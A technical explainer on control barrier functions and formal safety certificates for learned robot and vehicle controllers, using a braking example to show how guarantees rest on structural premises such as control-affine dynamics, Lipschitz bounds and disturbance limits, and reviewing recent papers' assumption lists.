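# How formal safety certificates for learned controllers depend on unverified structural assumptions

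## What does a safety certificate for a learned controller prove?

A safety certificate is a function or proof showing that a controlled machine stays within a set of safe states if stated premises hold. Engineers have built such certificates for cars that keep their distance, drones, robot arms and walking robots. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo worked out the conditions under which a moving system stays inside a set. Neural networks now choose the commands in many of these machines, and nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will do in a situation it wasn't trained on. A certificate can still cover such a machine, because the argument is about how the machine moves and which commands it can carry out. But the certificate proves less than the word "safe" suggests, as the example of a vehicle rolling towards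 a wall shows.

### The plant and its safe states

The plant is the physical system being controlled, here the vehicle itself with its tyres and brakes, not the equations that describe it. Its state, x, is the list of numbers that affect what happens next, here position and speed. A command, u, is the signal sent to the actuators, here the brakes and motors. A feedback controller is a rule that maps measurements of the state to commands many times a second. The plant and controller together form a closed loop. A learned controller is one whose rule comes from fitting data or from reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward).

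Let the vehicle be p metres from the wall and closing at v metres per second. Its brakes can take off at most 1 m/s², that is, one metre per second of speed every second. The command u is the deceleration, anywhere from −1 (speeding up towards the wall) to 1 (full braking), and the equations of motion are

dp/dt = −v and dv/dt = −u.

The vehicle must never reach a state with p below zero. It does not follow that every state with p above zero is safe. At 1 metre from the wall and 2 m/s the vehicle has touched nothing, yet it will crash at about 1.4 m/s however hard it brakes. Stopping from speed v takes v seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it uses up v²/2 metres. The safe set is therefore

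p ≥ v²/2

for a vehicle that is closing on the wall, and simply p ≥ 0 for one that is standing still or moving away. A speed of 2 m/s needs 2 metres; 4 m/s needs 8. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, derives the same set for any braking limit: divide v² by twice the limit.

A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. The set p ≥ v²/2 is forward invariant under any controller that brakes fully on reaching its edge. With these brakes, no controller can make the larger set p ≥ 0 forward invariant. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that is touching the wall and moving into it at the speed of light. The vehicle satisfies p ≥ 0 at that instant, but no brake can keep it in the set.

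A safety certificate proves that a set of accident-free states is forward invariant, meaning that a vehicle that starts in the set stays in it. It does not prove that the vehicle will make progress, so a vehicle that never moves is safe in this sense.

### The barrier condition

Since nobody can check every possible journey individually, a control barrier function (CBF) provides an inequality to check at each state instead. The standard version applies to control-affine plants, whose dynamics have the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, so that the command u enters linearly. The drift f(x) is how the state changes when the command is zero, and g(x) is the effect of each unit of command. For the vehicle, f is (−v, 0) and g is (0, −1).

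Next comes a function h that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. For the closing vehicle, h = p − v²/2 will do: it is the distance left over after an emergency stop. Such an h is a CBF if, at every state x in the region where the designer claims safety,

sup over u in U of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u] ≥ −α(h(x)).

U is the set of commands that the actuators can deliver, and "sup over u in U" (the supremum) is the largest value the bracket can take over those commands. L_f h, the Lie derivative of h along f, is the rate at which h changes through drift alone, and L_g h times u is what the command adds to that rate, so the whole bracket is the rate of change of h. On the right, α (alpha) is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, often h times a positive constant. The inequality means that at every state, some allowed command keeps h from falling faster than α(h). h may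 therefore fall quickly deep inside the safe set but not at all at the edge, where h is zero.

For the closing vehicle, the bracketed expression equals v(u − 1). Full braking makes it zero, and −α(h) is zero or less everywhere in the safe set, so the condition holds. Distance alone, h = p, would not have worked. Its rate of change is −v, which does not depend on the command u, so when the inequality fails, no choice of u can make it hold at that instant.

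Older barrier conditions required that h never decrease anywhere. Under that rule, this vehicle would have to brake fully as soon as it moved, even a kilometre from the wall. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) presents the looser condition with α, which restricts the vehicle only as it nears the edge. This condition has since become standard, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses the same inequality.

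The theorem that turns the inequality into a guarantee has three conditions. The slope of h must be nonzero on the edge of the set, the controller must choose commands that satisfy the inequality, and those commands must be Lipschitz continuous in the state. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input over a domain. This constant must be finite around each state so that each starting point leads to exactly one path. Under these conditions, the set is forward invariant, because a path could leave it only if h fell below zero, and the inequality prevents h from decreasing when it equals zero.

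A safety filter puts the inequality to work. It sits between the controller and the plant and replaces each command with the nearest one that satisfies the condition. Because the plant is control-affine, the condition is linear in u, and finding the nearest command is a quadratic programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve very fast. Ames and colleagues mention controllers of this type running 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars. With α(h) = h, the vehicle's filter enforces u ≥ 1 − h/v. At a closing speed of 2 m/s this gives:

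| Distance to wall (m) | h (m) | Least braking the filter allows (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | −1 (any command passes) |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

At 3 metres, a learned controller that commands 0.8 gets its way, and one that commands 0.2 gets 0.5 instead.

The last row leaves no braking in reserve. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a CBF with a strict inequality, which also ensures that the filter's commands vary continuously. The wall example meets this definition only if the designer keeps some braking in reserve. For instance, if the designer draws the edge as if the brakes managed only 0.9 m/s², the vehicle must be at least 2.2 metres from the wall at 2 m/s, and it has a little braking to spare whenever it is still approaching the wall.

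### Lyapunov functions and reachability

A Lyapunov function is a kind of generalised energy. It is zero at a chosen resting state, positive everywhere else, and never increases while the closed loop runs. A pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still, and Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, recommend thinking of the general case in the same way. Lyapunov functions are mainly used to prove stability, meaning that a system settles at the chosen resting state. They can also prove safety, since a system that starts below a given energy level stays below it. But this also requires that the system never leave any smaller region of the same kind once inside it, which Ames and colleagues, in their 2019 overview, consider overly restrictive when the only aim is safety.

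Reachability analysis starts from the accident and works backwards. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) separates the failure set, where the accident has already happened, from the backward reachable tube, the states from which it is inevitable. For the vehicle, the failure set is p < 0 and the tube includes every closing state with p < v²/2. The remaining states form the largest set that any controller could keep safe, so a valid CBF can certify all or part of that set but no more. The usual method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, treats control as a game against an opponent who always picks the worst disturbance within set limits. It is the most general of these tools, but standard solvers lay a grid over all possible states, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Derajić puts the practical limit at five or six variables.

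### What the learning leaves unproved

The controller, the model of the plant or the certificate itself can be learned, and each leaves a different gap in the safety guarantee.

A learned controller is easiest to certify when it sits behind a filter, because the proof does not depend on the network. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) puts a CBF filter behind π0.5, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Over 1,600 simulated episodes, the share without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, with no retraining. The guarantee does not cover task success, which fell from 49.5% to 39.0% in the tests that varied the target object. It holds only if the sensors do not underestimate the obstacles and the arm follows the commanded velocities closely enough. Certifying a controller without a filter is harder because the proof has to cover the commands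 that the network would give at every state.

When the model is learned, the certificate proves safety only for the fitted equations. The true motion differs from them by some error, which Dawson and colleagues write as two extra terms in the CBF inequality, one of which multiplies the command. Data can shrink these terms, but a proof still needs a bound on the remaining error. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) separates this use of data from the training of the controller. The controller learns freely inside a safe set, and the method uses new information about the plant to update that set.

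A learned certificate is a network trained to behave like h. Training penalises violations of the CBF condition at sampled states, perhaps a hundred thousand of them, so having no violations shows only that the condition holds at those samples. Derajić warns that a learned safety function "is not automatically a certificate". A small error near the edge of the safe set can flip the sign of h and label a state safe when failure from it is unavoidable, and a wrong slope can produce a wrong constraint even where the sign is right. Until someone proves the condition over the whole set and under the real input limits, the function is only a candidate CBF. One way to cover the states between samples is to check the condition on a grid, with a margin, and use a Lipschitz constant to show that it also holds between neighbouring points.

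### From the model to the real vehicle

All of these results, learned or not, have the same logical form:

the model satisfies the property, AND the premises hold of the world, THEREFORE the real system is safe.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a survey of the assumptions behind published guarantees, expresses this as a formula. An abstract guarantee is a property of the model, an operational guarantee is a property of the real machine, and the assumptions are needed to infer the second from the first. A mathematical proof can establish the abstract guarantee but not the assumptions, which are claims about physical things such as brakes and roads. Engineers can beforehand gather measurements that support the assumptions, or they can add a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether an assumption still appears to hold.

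The most important premises here are structural premises, which are assumptions about the form or limits of the plant, its disturbances or its actuators. The braking example depends on four of them.

The equation dv/dt = −u is control-affine. In this equation, half the command gives half the deceleration at any speed. The filter used this to calculate that 0.5 was enough at 3 metres.

When the equations are known, a Lipschitz bound only ensures that each starting state has one future. It matters more when the braking law has to be inferred from tests. Suppose a team measures full braking at 1 m/s and at 2 m/s and finds a deceleration of 1 m/s² both times. These measurements alone don't limit the deceleration at 1.5 m/s. If the team also assumes a Lipschitz bound of 0.1 m/s² for each metre per second of speed, the deceleration at 1.5 m/s must be at least 0.95 m/s².

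The disturbance bound is the assumed maximum size of the forces or errors that the model leaves out, such as a tailwind or a slope. The example sets it to zero. If disturbances can accelerate the vehicle towards the wall by up to d m/s², where d < 1, the guaranteed braking falls to 1 − d m/s² and the safe set shrinks to p ≥ v²/(2(1 − d)).

The known-actuation assumption is that the brakes can deliver the 1 m/s² in "at most 1 m/s²" and, though this is unstated, that they do so the instant the command arrives. It enters the CBF condition through U, the set over which the supremum is taken. In their 2016 work on adaptive cruise control, Ames and colleagues first let U include any wheel force, and the simulated car kept its distance but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration and braking. They then built a second barrier function for a bounded force, which keeps enough distance for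 the braking the car is allowed to use.

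## Which premises do published guarantees state, and which do they omit?

The braking example has four structural premises, and a published guarantee for a robot or a car usually has more. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines that software controls. Of these papers, 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about runtime assurance, which means checking and correcting a machine while it operates.

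### What the survey counted

Authors rarely label every assumption, so the three researchers searched for phrases such as "given", "subject to" and "provided that" as well as the word "assume". They restated each assumption as a claim that could be false and tried to write it in symbols. They also recorded which guarantee depended on it and what its authors said would happen if the assumption did not hold. They then gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, which they grouped into four categories. To check their work, they coded 10–20% of the material twice.

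The survey excluded papers with no obvious guarantee, papers too similar to ones already included, and papers on security, real-time scheduling and human interaction. It also dropped assumptions that no observation could contradict, such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably".

| Category | Share of tags | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | Form of the equations, their match to the plant, properties of neural networks |
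| External constraints | 19.0% | Surroundings, people, faults, outside tools such as simulators |
| Physical | 18.7% | Laws of motion, actuator limits, starting states, timing |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | Sensor noise and delay, reliability of learned detectors |

The percentages are shares of the 637 tags, not of the 423 assumptions, because one assumption can have several tags. Under these definitions, the control-affine form and the Lipschitz bound in the braking example would probably count as modelling, the disturbance bound as an external constraint, and the braking limit as physical. Actuator limits have their own tag, which makes up less than 6% of the total. That figure may be too low, since an author can write the limit into the definition of U without calling it an assumption.

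Explicit assumptions about neural networks are rare. The two neural tags together make up about 4% of all tags, or roughly 25, compared with 35.5% for the form of the equations and 14.3% for their match to the plant. These neural assumptions mostly concern training, for instance a Lipschitz bound on the network. More often, authors treat the network as an unspecified smooth function, and if the guarantee then fails, nobody can tell whether the network was responsible. Similarly, assumptions about perception make up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees, even though a missed obstacle can cause a crash.

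Li and colleagues make four recommendations. Authors should say whether a guarantee depends on where the system starts and, if it does, describe the set of permitted starting states and its size. They should state how much sensor noise, delay and missed detection the proof tolerates, and show how the result changes as these vary. The survey's model here is work by Yang and Ozay, whose safety proof holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing. Anyone who uses a neural network should publish a few numbers about it, such as a Lipschitz bound or the limits of its operating domain. For random uncertainty, the survey proposes a standard form:

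Pr_D[ Pr_Ω[guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the data collection, Ω is the randomness in a single run, and α here is a probability, not the function in the barrier condition. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of repeated data collections would produce a system that satisfies its guarantee in at least 99% of runs.

The researchers acknowledge three limits to their counts. The tag for the form of the equations is so broad that it may include assumptions that belong under other tags. Their search terms favoured modelling and verification over perception and deployment, which probably inflates the top row of the table. Authors may also omit assumptions to save space, so gaps in the literature do not necessarily mean that deployed machines have the same gaps.

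A more important limit for certificates is that the counts cannot show whether any assumption was true, since a false disturbance bound is counted the same way as a true one. The survey's data table has a column for the consequences of failure but none for evidence that the assumption holds. The same is true of the public form the researchers use to collect further examples, *Collecting Papers on Assumptions and Guarantees in Cyber-Physical Systems*.

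### Three kinds of premise

Different premises require different evidence. Some are true by design, and engineers can check them by inspecting something they built, chose or recorded. For example, they can confirm that a controller's commands stay between −2 and 2 by checking that its last step clips its output to that range.

Other premises can be partly measured. A team can test a vehicle's brakes a hundred times and measure a deceleration of at least 1 m/s² each time, but it cannot test them at every temperature and state of wear.

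The remaining premises are assertions about how an unknown plant behaves at states where nobody has observed it. One example is the Lipschitz bound that filled the gap between the two braking tests.

Premises stated in the same words can differ in kind. A Lipschitz bound on a network with known weights holds by design and can be computed from those weights, whereas a Lipschitz bound on an unknown plant is an assumption.

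### The assumption lists of three recent papers

*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter that learns a model of the plant while it runs. The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error bar to each prediction. When the error bars are so wide that no command passes the filter, the controller tries the command that looks safest on an optimistic reading of the data, measures the result and updates the model. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the controller learns enough before the system can leave the safe set.

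Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, start from known equations and use samples and Lipschitz constants to check a learned candidate control barrier function. Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares (2026), in *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning*, compute a controller and its certificate directly from recordings of a plant with unknown coefficients. All three teams test their methods only in simulation.

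| Paper | Premise | Value given | Authors' support for it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capone and colleagues | Commands enter linearly | – | Many physical systems have this form | Asserted |
| | The state changes no faster than a known rate | None | None | Measurable in part |
| | Some allowed command always meets the barrier condition with a margin ε to spare | None | "Not very conservative" if a CBF exists | Asserted |
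| | The plant's RKHS norm is below a known bound | None | Advice on choosing kernels | Asserted |
| | Measurement errors are independent and rarely large | None | None | Measurable in part |
| | The original controller is Lipschitz | – | Most neural networks are | True by design |
| Mulagaleti and Del Prete | The controller issues only allowed commands | −2 to 2 | Built into the controller | True by design |
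| | h separates the safe states from the unsafe ones | – | Existing methods can check this | True by design |
| | Lipschitz constant of h | 1.6854 | Established methods for networks | True by design |
| | Lipschitz constant of the closed loop | 1.4325 | Estimation by sampling | Asserted, though computable |
| Modares and colleagues | All nonlinear terms come from a known list | Sines, squares and cubes | "Standard" | Asserted |
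| | Disturbance bound | 0.005, 0.01 and 0.03 | None | Measurable in part |
| | Some feedback can stabilise the plant | – | None | Asserted |
| | The safe set is a polytope fixed in advance | Several | Three reasons and an illustration | True by design |
| | The recorded data are varied enough | 20 or 80 samples | A numerical check | True by design |
| | The listed nonlinear terms are Lipschitz | Computed | The terms are known | True by design |

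How fully a paper justifies a premise is a poor guide to how much that premise needs justification. Modares and colleagues argue most fully for the shape of the safe set, which they are free to choose, but offer no argument for the disturbance bound, on which their results depend heavily. In a three-variable example, one version of their method certifies a box reaching 1.78 units either side of zero when the bound is 0.005. At 0.01 the box shrinks to 1.37, and at 0.03 none of their methods certifies even a box of 0.5. The bound holds in the simulation because they draw the disturbances from within it, but on a real plant someone would have to measure it.

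Their list of nonlinear terms raises a similar problem. The model is

x(t+1) = A Z(x(t)) + B u(t) + w(t),

where A and B are unknown matrices, w is the disturbance, and Z contains the state and every nonlinear term the plant is supposed to have. The authors call this "standard" and cite earlier papers that assume it too, which is evidence about the field but not about any plant. One of their tests is a simulated robot arm with a soft joint, whose equations contain a sine and a cube. The list contains the same sine and cube. If a real joint had friction of some other form, the missing term would have to fit inside the disturbance bound. The Lipschitz premise in the last row of the table depends on the list as well: the constant is correct for the listed terms, whether or not the plant has others.

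The most demanding premise in Capone and colleagues' guarantee is the bound on the RKHS norm. This norm measures how complicated a function is relative to a chosen kernel, a formula for how similar the plant's behaviour is assumed to be at two different states. The bound helps to set the width of every error bar, so if it is too small, the filter can pass commands that it should block. Capone and colleagues acknowledge that the premise depends on choosing the kernel correctly. When little is known about the plant, they suggest kernels flexible enough to approximate any continuous function, which helps with the choice of kernel but does not provide the bound. In the simulations, they fit the kernel's settings to 10 data points.

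The margin ε is also hard to check, because h is known but the plant is not. Until someone establishes this premise, h is only a candidate CBF. The paper calls the premise "not very conservative" when introducing it and later concedes that it "can seem strict".

These missing values make the theorem hard to apply. It requires measurements frequent enough that the plant cannot cross its safety margin before the model has improved. The longest permitted interval between measurements depends on ε, the rate bound and the RKHS bound, among other quantities. The published inequality is reversed, giving a minimum interval where the proof needs a maximum. The main simulations take a measurement every 0.00001 seconds and stay safe, but without the values a reader cannot check whether the theorem covers them. In tests of 100 simulations at each of several sampling rates, failures appeared at the lower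 rates.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete do give their numbers, so a reader can see what depends on them. Their samples must lie close enough together that every state in the region is within a distance r of one, where

r ≤ [δ + (ᾱ − α)|γ|] / [L_h L_f + (1 − ᾱ)L_h].

Here δ is the margin by which each sample must pass, and |γ| measures how far inside the set the region lies. The constants α and ᾱ limit how fast a state may approach the edge, α at the samples and ᾱ everywhere. L_h and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of h and of the closed loop. In the run with ᾱ = 0.8, r is about 0.004 near the edge of the set, and the check takes 111,581 samples. If the true L_f were twice the estimate, r would have to be about half as large.

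The proof therefore needs a value of L_f at least as large as the true one. The paper suggests comparing many pairs of states and taking the steepest change, but notes that this gives a lower bound. It also mentions combining a Lipschitz constant for the controller with the known dynamics, but leaves such methods out of scope and does not explain how 1.4325 was obtained. Someone could close this gap by computing a true upper bound, because the equations and the controller are both known. If the plant were unknown, the equations needed for that calculation would not be available.

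### Premises that are only implied

All three methods need the exact state of the plant at the moment of decision, but none of the lists of premises includes this requirement. Capone and colleagues allow for noise in the measured rate of change but not in the measured state. Modares and colleagues leave measurement noise to future work.

Two of the three papers, one by Capone and colleagues and the other by Mulagaleti and Del Prete, have no disturbance term in their equations. Mulagaleti and Del Prete mention uncertain systems only as a future extension. Their certificate also covers only the instants at which the model updates, which are 0.1 seconds apart in their example, and not the plant's continuous motion between them.

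The known-actuation premise is mostly implicit too. Modares and colleagues show how to add limits on the command and impose one in the three-variable example, but they mention none for the robot arm. They also treat B as constant, so a command has the same effect at every state. This premise is stronger than assuming the control-affine form, and it appears in the equation but not among the numbered assumptions.

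Capone and colleagues require the set of allowed commands to be bounded, but the bound can be very loose. Their simulated quadrotor may use a thrust acceleration of up to 15,000, about 1,500 times the value of 9.81 used for gravity. A filter with that much thrust available will nearly always find a command that satisfies the barrier condition, but a real quadrotor could not carry out that command.

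## What if commands do not act linearly on the system?

Capone and colleagues justify assuming that commands enter linearly by saying that many physical systems have this form. Many do, but whether a given machine does depends on which quantity its designer treats as the command. For example, the force on a robot's joint enters the equations of motion linearly, but the electrical signal that produces the force may not.

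### What the linear form makes possible

The filter can use a quadratic programme because the barrier condition of a control-affine plant is linear in u. With one command, the condition sets a threshold, such as u ≥ 1 − h/v for the vehicle approaching the wall. With two commands, such as braking and steering, it allows every combination on one side of a straight line. A second obstacle adds another line. The combinations that satisfy both conditions form a region without dents or gaps, so there is exactly one nearest safe command and a solver cannot get stuck on a worse one.

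In a general plant, dx/dt = f(x, u), the command u can appear anywhere in the formula. The safety theorem still holds, and Ames, Notomista and colleagues (2020) state the barrier condition for any such f in *Integral Control Barrier Functions for Dynamically Defined Control Laws*. But the safe commands may now form separate regions, such as hard swerves to the left and to the right, and finding the nearest safe command is then a non-convex problem. A filter that has to return a command every few milliseconds needs a bound on its computing time, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that the worst-case time for this problem is difficult to bound.

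Linearity also helps to prove that a well-behaved safe controller exists. De Sa and Ames (2026) show in *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* that a control-affine plant with a strict CBF always has a smooth safe controller if the commands have no limits. They pick a safe command near each state and blend neighbouring choices with a weighted average. This works because a weighted average of commands that satisfy a linear inequality also satisfies it. If the rate of change of h depended on u², the commands 1 and −1 might both be safe while their average, zero, was not.

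Filters that work in discrete time steps require the barrier function h at the next step to be at least a set fraction of its current value. An affine plant alone does not make this condition linear in the command u, but the condition is linear when h is also affine in the next state, as *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) notes.

### Machines that have the form and machines that do not

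Acceleration is proportional to force, so a rigid machine whose commands are forces or torques is control-affine, however complicated its joints are. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give robot arms, quadrotors and the cartpole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, as examples in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*. Nonlinearity in the command usually arises between the controller's signal and the resulting force.

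A propeller's thrust is roughly proportional to the square of its speed, so doubling the speed roughly quadruples the thrust. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2022) describes this model as commonly used. *On executing aggressive quadrotor attitude tracking maneuvers under actuator constraints* (2018) avoids this nonlinearity by assuming that the command is the thrust itself. The choice of command also explains why *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives drones as an example of a non-affine system, while Zhou and colleagues, whose model takes thrust and turning rates as commands, call quadrotors affine.

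Tyre force grows with steering or braking until the grip runs out, and then it levels off. According to *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, 2026), a car with saturating tyres, a limit on how fast the steering can turn and a lag in the motor is not control-affine. Aerodynamic forces on aircraft can also depend nonlinearly on the control surfaces. The F-16 model in *Loss of Control Prevention of an Agile Aircraft* (2024) uses polynomials in the states and control-surface deflections, and any squared deflection or product of two deflections breaks the affine form. The survey *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) reports that most aircraft control methods try to convert the equations to a standard affine form, for example by defining intermediate commands.

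### The braking example with curved brakes

Suppose the filter's model is still dv/dt = −u, but the brakes really deliver u − 0.3u².

| Command u | Braking in the model (m/s²) | True braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.425 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.657 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

The vehicle is 0.6 metres from the wall and closing at 1 m/s. In the model h is 0.1, so the filter requires a command of at least 0.9. A steady deceleration of 0.9 m/s² would stop the vehicle in 0.56 metres, but the command produces only 0.657 m/s², which would take 0.76 metres. The filter will command more as the wall approaches, but even full braking from the start would take 0.71 metres, and the vehicle would hit the wall at 0.4 m/s. The true safe set is p ≥ v²/1.4, and the vehicle was outside it before the filter acted. The filter's calculation would not reveal the mistake, because every command it sends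 satisfies its inequality.

Vamsi and colleagues observed this type of failure in simulated races. They added a conventional CBF filter to a planner that steers a small car round obstacles. The filter's equations leave out tyre saturation and actuator lag. They compared this setup with their own filter, which uses a learned non-affine model. The table gives the number of runs, out of 200, in which the car crashed or left the track.

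| Speed (m/s) | Planner alone | With the simple-model filter | With the learned-model filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 | 58 | 0 |
| 4.0 | 12 | 70 | 0 |

The filter with the wrong model was far more dangerous than no filter. It is unclear how much of this was due to non-affinity, because the simple model also left out the lag and the two filters used different barrier functions. The car stalled more often with the learned-model filter, in 31 runs at the higher speed compared with 20 for the planner alone.

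### Testing for linearity with three commands

In a control-affine plant, all second and higher derivatives with respect to the command are zero, as Hallmark and Zhao (2026), in *Improving INDI for Input Nonaffine Systems via Learning-Based Nonlinear Control Allocation*, point out. This suggests a simple test. Put the vehicle in one state, apply u = 0, 0.5 and 1, measure the deceleration a each time, and take the second difference:

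a(1) − 2a(0.5) + a(0).

This test gives zero for a straight line, whatever its slope and starting value. For the curved brakes it gives 0.7 − 0.85 + 0 = −0.15, so the plant is not affine. The result is negative because each further unit of command adds less braking. If a plant has two commands, they also need to be tested together. Braking and steering share tyre grip, so each could look linear on its own while the effect of one depended on the other.

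A result of zero does not prove that the plant is affine. Brakes that deliver 4u³ − 6u² + 3u give exactly 0, 0.5 and 1 at the three test commands, but at u = 0.75 they give 0.5625, a quarter less than the model predicts. Testing more commands narrows the gaps, but bounding the error between them still requires assuming a limit on how sharply the response can bend. If its second derivative never exceeds M in size, then between test commands 0.5 apart the response differs from the straight line joining them by at most M/32. But M is an assumption about untested commands. The result also applies only to the state tested, and brakes that respond linearly on a dry road may not do so on ice.

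Measurement noise can hide curvature. If each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s², the second difference has a standard deviation of √6 × 0.05, or about 0.12, so a true value of −0.15 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Averaging six repeats of each command reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, which puts −0.15 three standard deviations from zero. With smaller commands of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, the second difference shrinks to −0.0375, and reaching the same confidence requires sixteen times as many runs.

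The test also assumes that the vehicle can return to the same state for each command. A simulator can reset the state exactly, but a real vehicle slows down as soon as it brakes. Suppose the brakes are linear and drag adds 0.1 m/s² of deceleration for each metre per second of speed. A team measures u = 0 and u = 0.5 at 2 m/s, then u = 1 when the vehicle has slowed to 1 m/s. The readings are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.1 m/s², and the second difference is −0.1, although the plant is affine. To use readings from nearby states, the team needs a Lipschitz bound on how the response varies with the state, which is another structural premise. If that bound is L and all readings come from within r of the intended state, the second difference can be wrong by up to 4Lr.

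The test matters most at the edge of the safe set, but it is also hardest to run there, because the vehicle must brake fully and nobody can safely try u = 0. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, raise the same difficulty for learning in general, since collecting the data needed to characterise a plant fully may require commands that could damage it.

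### Choosing a different command

The simplest remedy is a change of variable. Voros, Li and colleagues (2025) built a filter that keeps a vehicle in its lane, and they made their model control-affine by using the tangent of the steering angle as the command. *Physical Interaction and Manipulation of the Environment using Aerial Robots* (2022) does the same for multirotors by using squared propeller speeds as the commands. For the curved brakes, the new command would be w = u − 0.3u². The plant becomes dv/dt = −w, with w at most 0.7, and the filter converts each w back to u before sending the command. To get 0.5 m/s² of braking, it sends u = 0.613.

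The guarantee now depends on the curve. If the brakes follow u − 0.4u² when hot, a command of 0.613 produces only 0.46 m/s². A real multirotor's response also depends on effects that a change of variable cannot remove. *Battery-Aware Predictive Trajectory Planning and Control for Multirotors Under Disturbances* (2026) models two of them: the top propeller speed falls as the battery drains, and the motors take time to respond.

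A designer who does not know the curve may still know that braking never falls more than 0.3 m/s² short of the command. The designer can then keep the straight-line model and treat the shortfall as a disturbance, which replaces the affine premise with a disturbance bound. With d = 0.3, the earlier formula for disturbances gives p ≥ v²/1.4, which is the true safe set.

Flight engineers often approximate the system's response as linear near the current command and recompute the approximation at every step. Hallmark and Zhao argue that this is unsound for non-affine plants because the error grows with the square of the change in command, and nothing in the standard method keeps that change small. On the curved brakes, a request for 0.65 m/s² yields 0.648 if the current command is 0.8, but only 0.523 if it is zero. An emergency stop involves this kind of large change. Avoiding the approximation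 generally means solving a non-convex problem. Hallmark and Zhao solve many examples in advance and train a network to imitate the solutions. The network is fast, but a safety certificate would also have to account for its errors.

### Making the command part of the state

Ames, Notomista and colleagues keep the non-affine plant and change what the filter chooses. In their integral control barrier function, the command u joins the position and speed as part of the state, and the filter chooses a correction s to its rate of change:

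du/dt = φ(x, u) + s,

where φ is the rate that the original controller wants. The function h now depends on both x and u, and the barrier condition becomes

(∂h/∂x) f(x, u) + (∂h/∂u)(φ(x, u) + s) ≥ −γ(h(x, u)),

where γ plays the part of α. However curved f is, the filter only has to evaluate it at the current u, which it knows. The unknown s enters linearly, so the filter solves a quadratic programme again. Some models already have this structure. In the quadrotor benchmark, each propeller's speed is a state that follows the commanded speed with a lag, so thrust depends on the square of a state while the command enters linearly.

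This method assumes that f(x, u) is known, including how the effect of a change in command varies. At full braking, the slope of the curved response is 0.4, so extra command has 0.4 times the effect it has in the straight-line model. The function h must also be valid in its new form, which means the inequality must already hold wherever changing u has no immediate effect on h. The basic theorem puts no limit on s, so it allows the command to change as fast as necessary.

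Vamsi and colleagues use this construction with a learned plant model, a learned controller and a learned h. They learn how the plant responds to commands by applying random ones from the whole permitted range, which is easy in a simulator. The learned response had a median error of 8.4%. Their filter enforces the actuator limits exactly and relaxes the barrier condition when it cannot satisfy both, so safety is only approximate. They also bound the difference between the command computed from the learned models and the one the true models would give. That bound applies to a simpler programme with one barrier condition, and they do not claim that its constants hold for the filter they tested.

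*Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Non-Control-Affine Systems* (Safari and Hoagg, 2026) applies a similar idea to a plan for the next few seconds. A list of numbers describes the plan, and the filter chooses how fast each number changes, which again makes the problem affine in the filter's choice. The filter predicts the vehicle's path under the plan and requires the whole path to stay in the safe set and end in a smaller set where a backup controller can keep the vehicle indefinitely. Safari and Hoagg prove that the filter always has a valid choice, because it can continue the current plan and then switch to the backup controller.

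The proof assumes an exact f(x, u), a backup controller and a set that this controller keeps forward invariant. In the paper's example, a simulated car crosses a field of 46 round obstacles, and the backup controller brakes without steering. The backup set consists of states whose clearance exceeds the stopping distance by a small margin. This is the same h as in the wall example, and it would also be wrong here if the car braked less strongly than the model predicts.

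The car stayed safe in all 100 tasks. With a four-second plan, the filter took about 1 millisecond per step, while a conventional planner that solves the full nonlinear problem took 19 to 57 milliseconds. However, the car obeyed the same equations as the filter's model, and its only non-affine term was the tangent of the steering angle. Voros and colleagues' substitution would remove that term, so the test is weak evidence about systems whose non-affine terms can't be removed this way.

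### Learned models with the affine form built in

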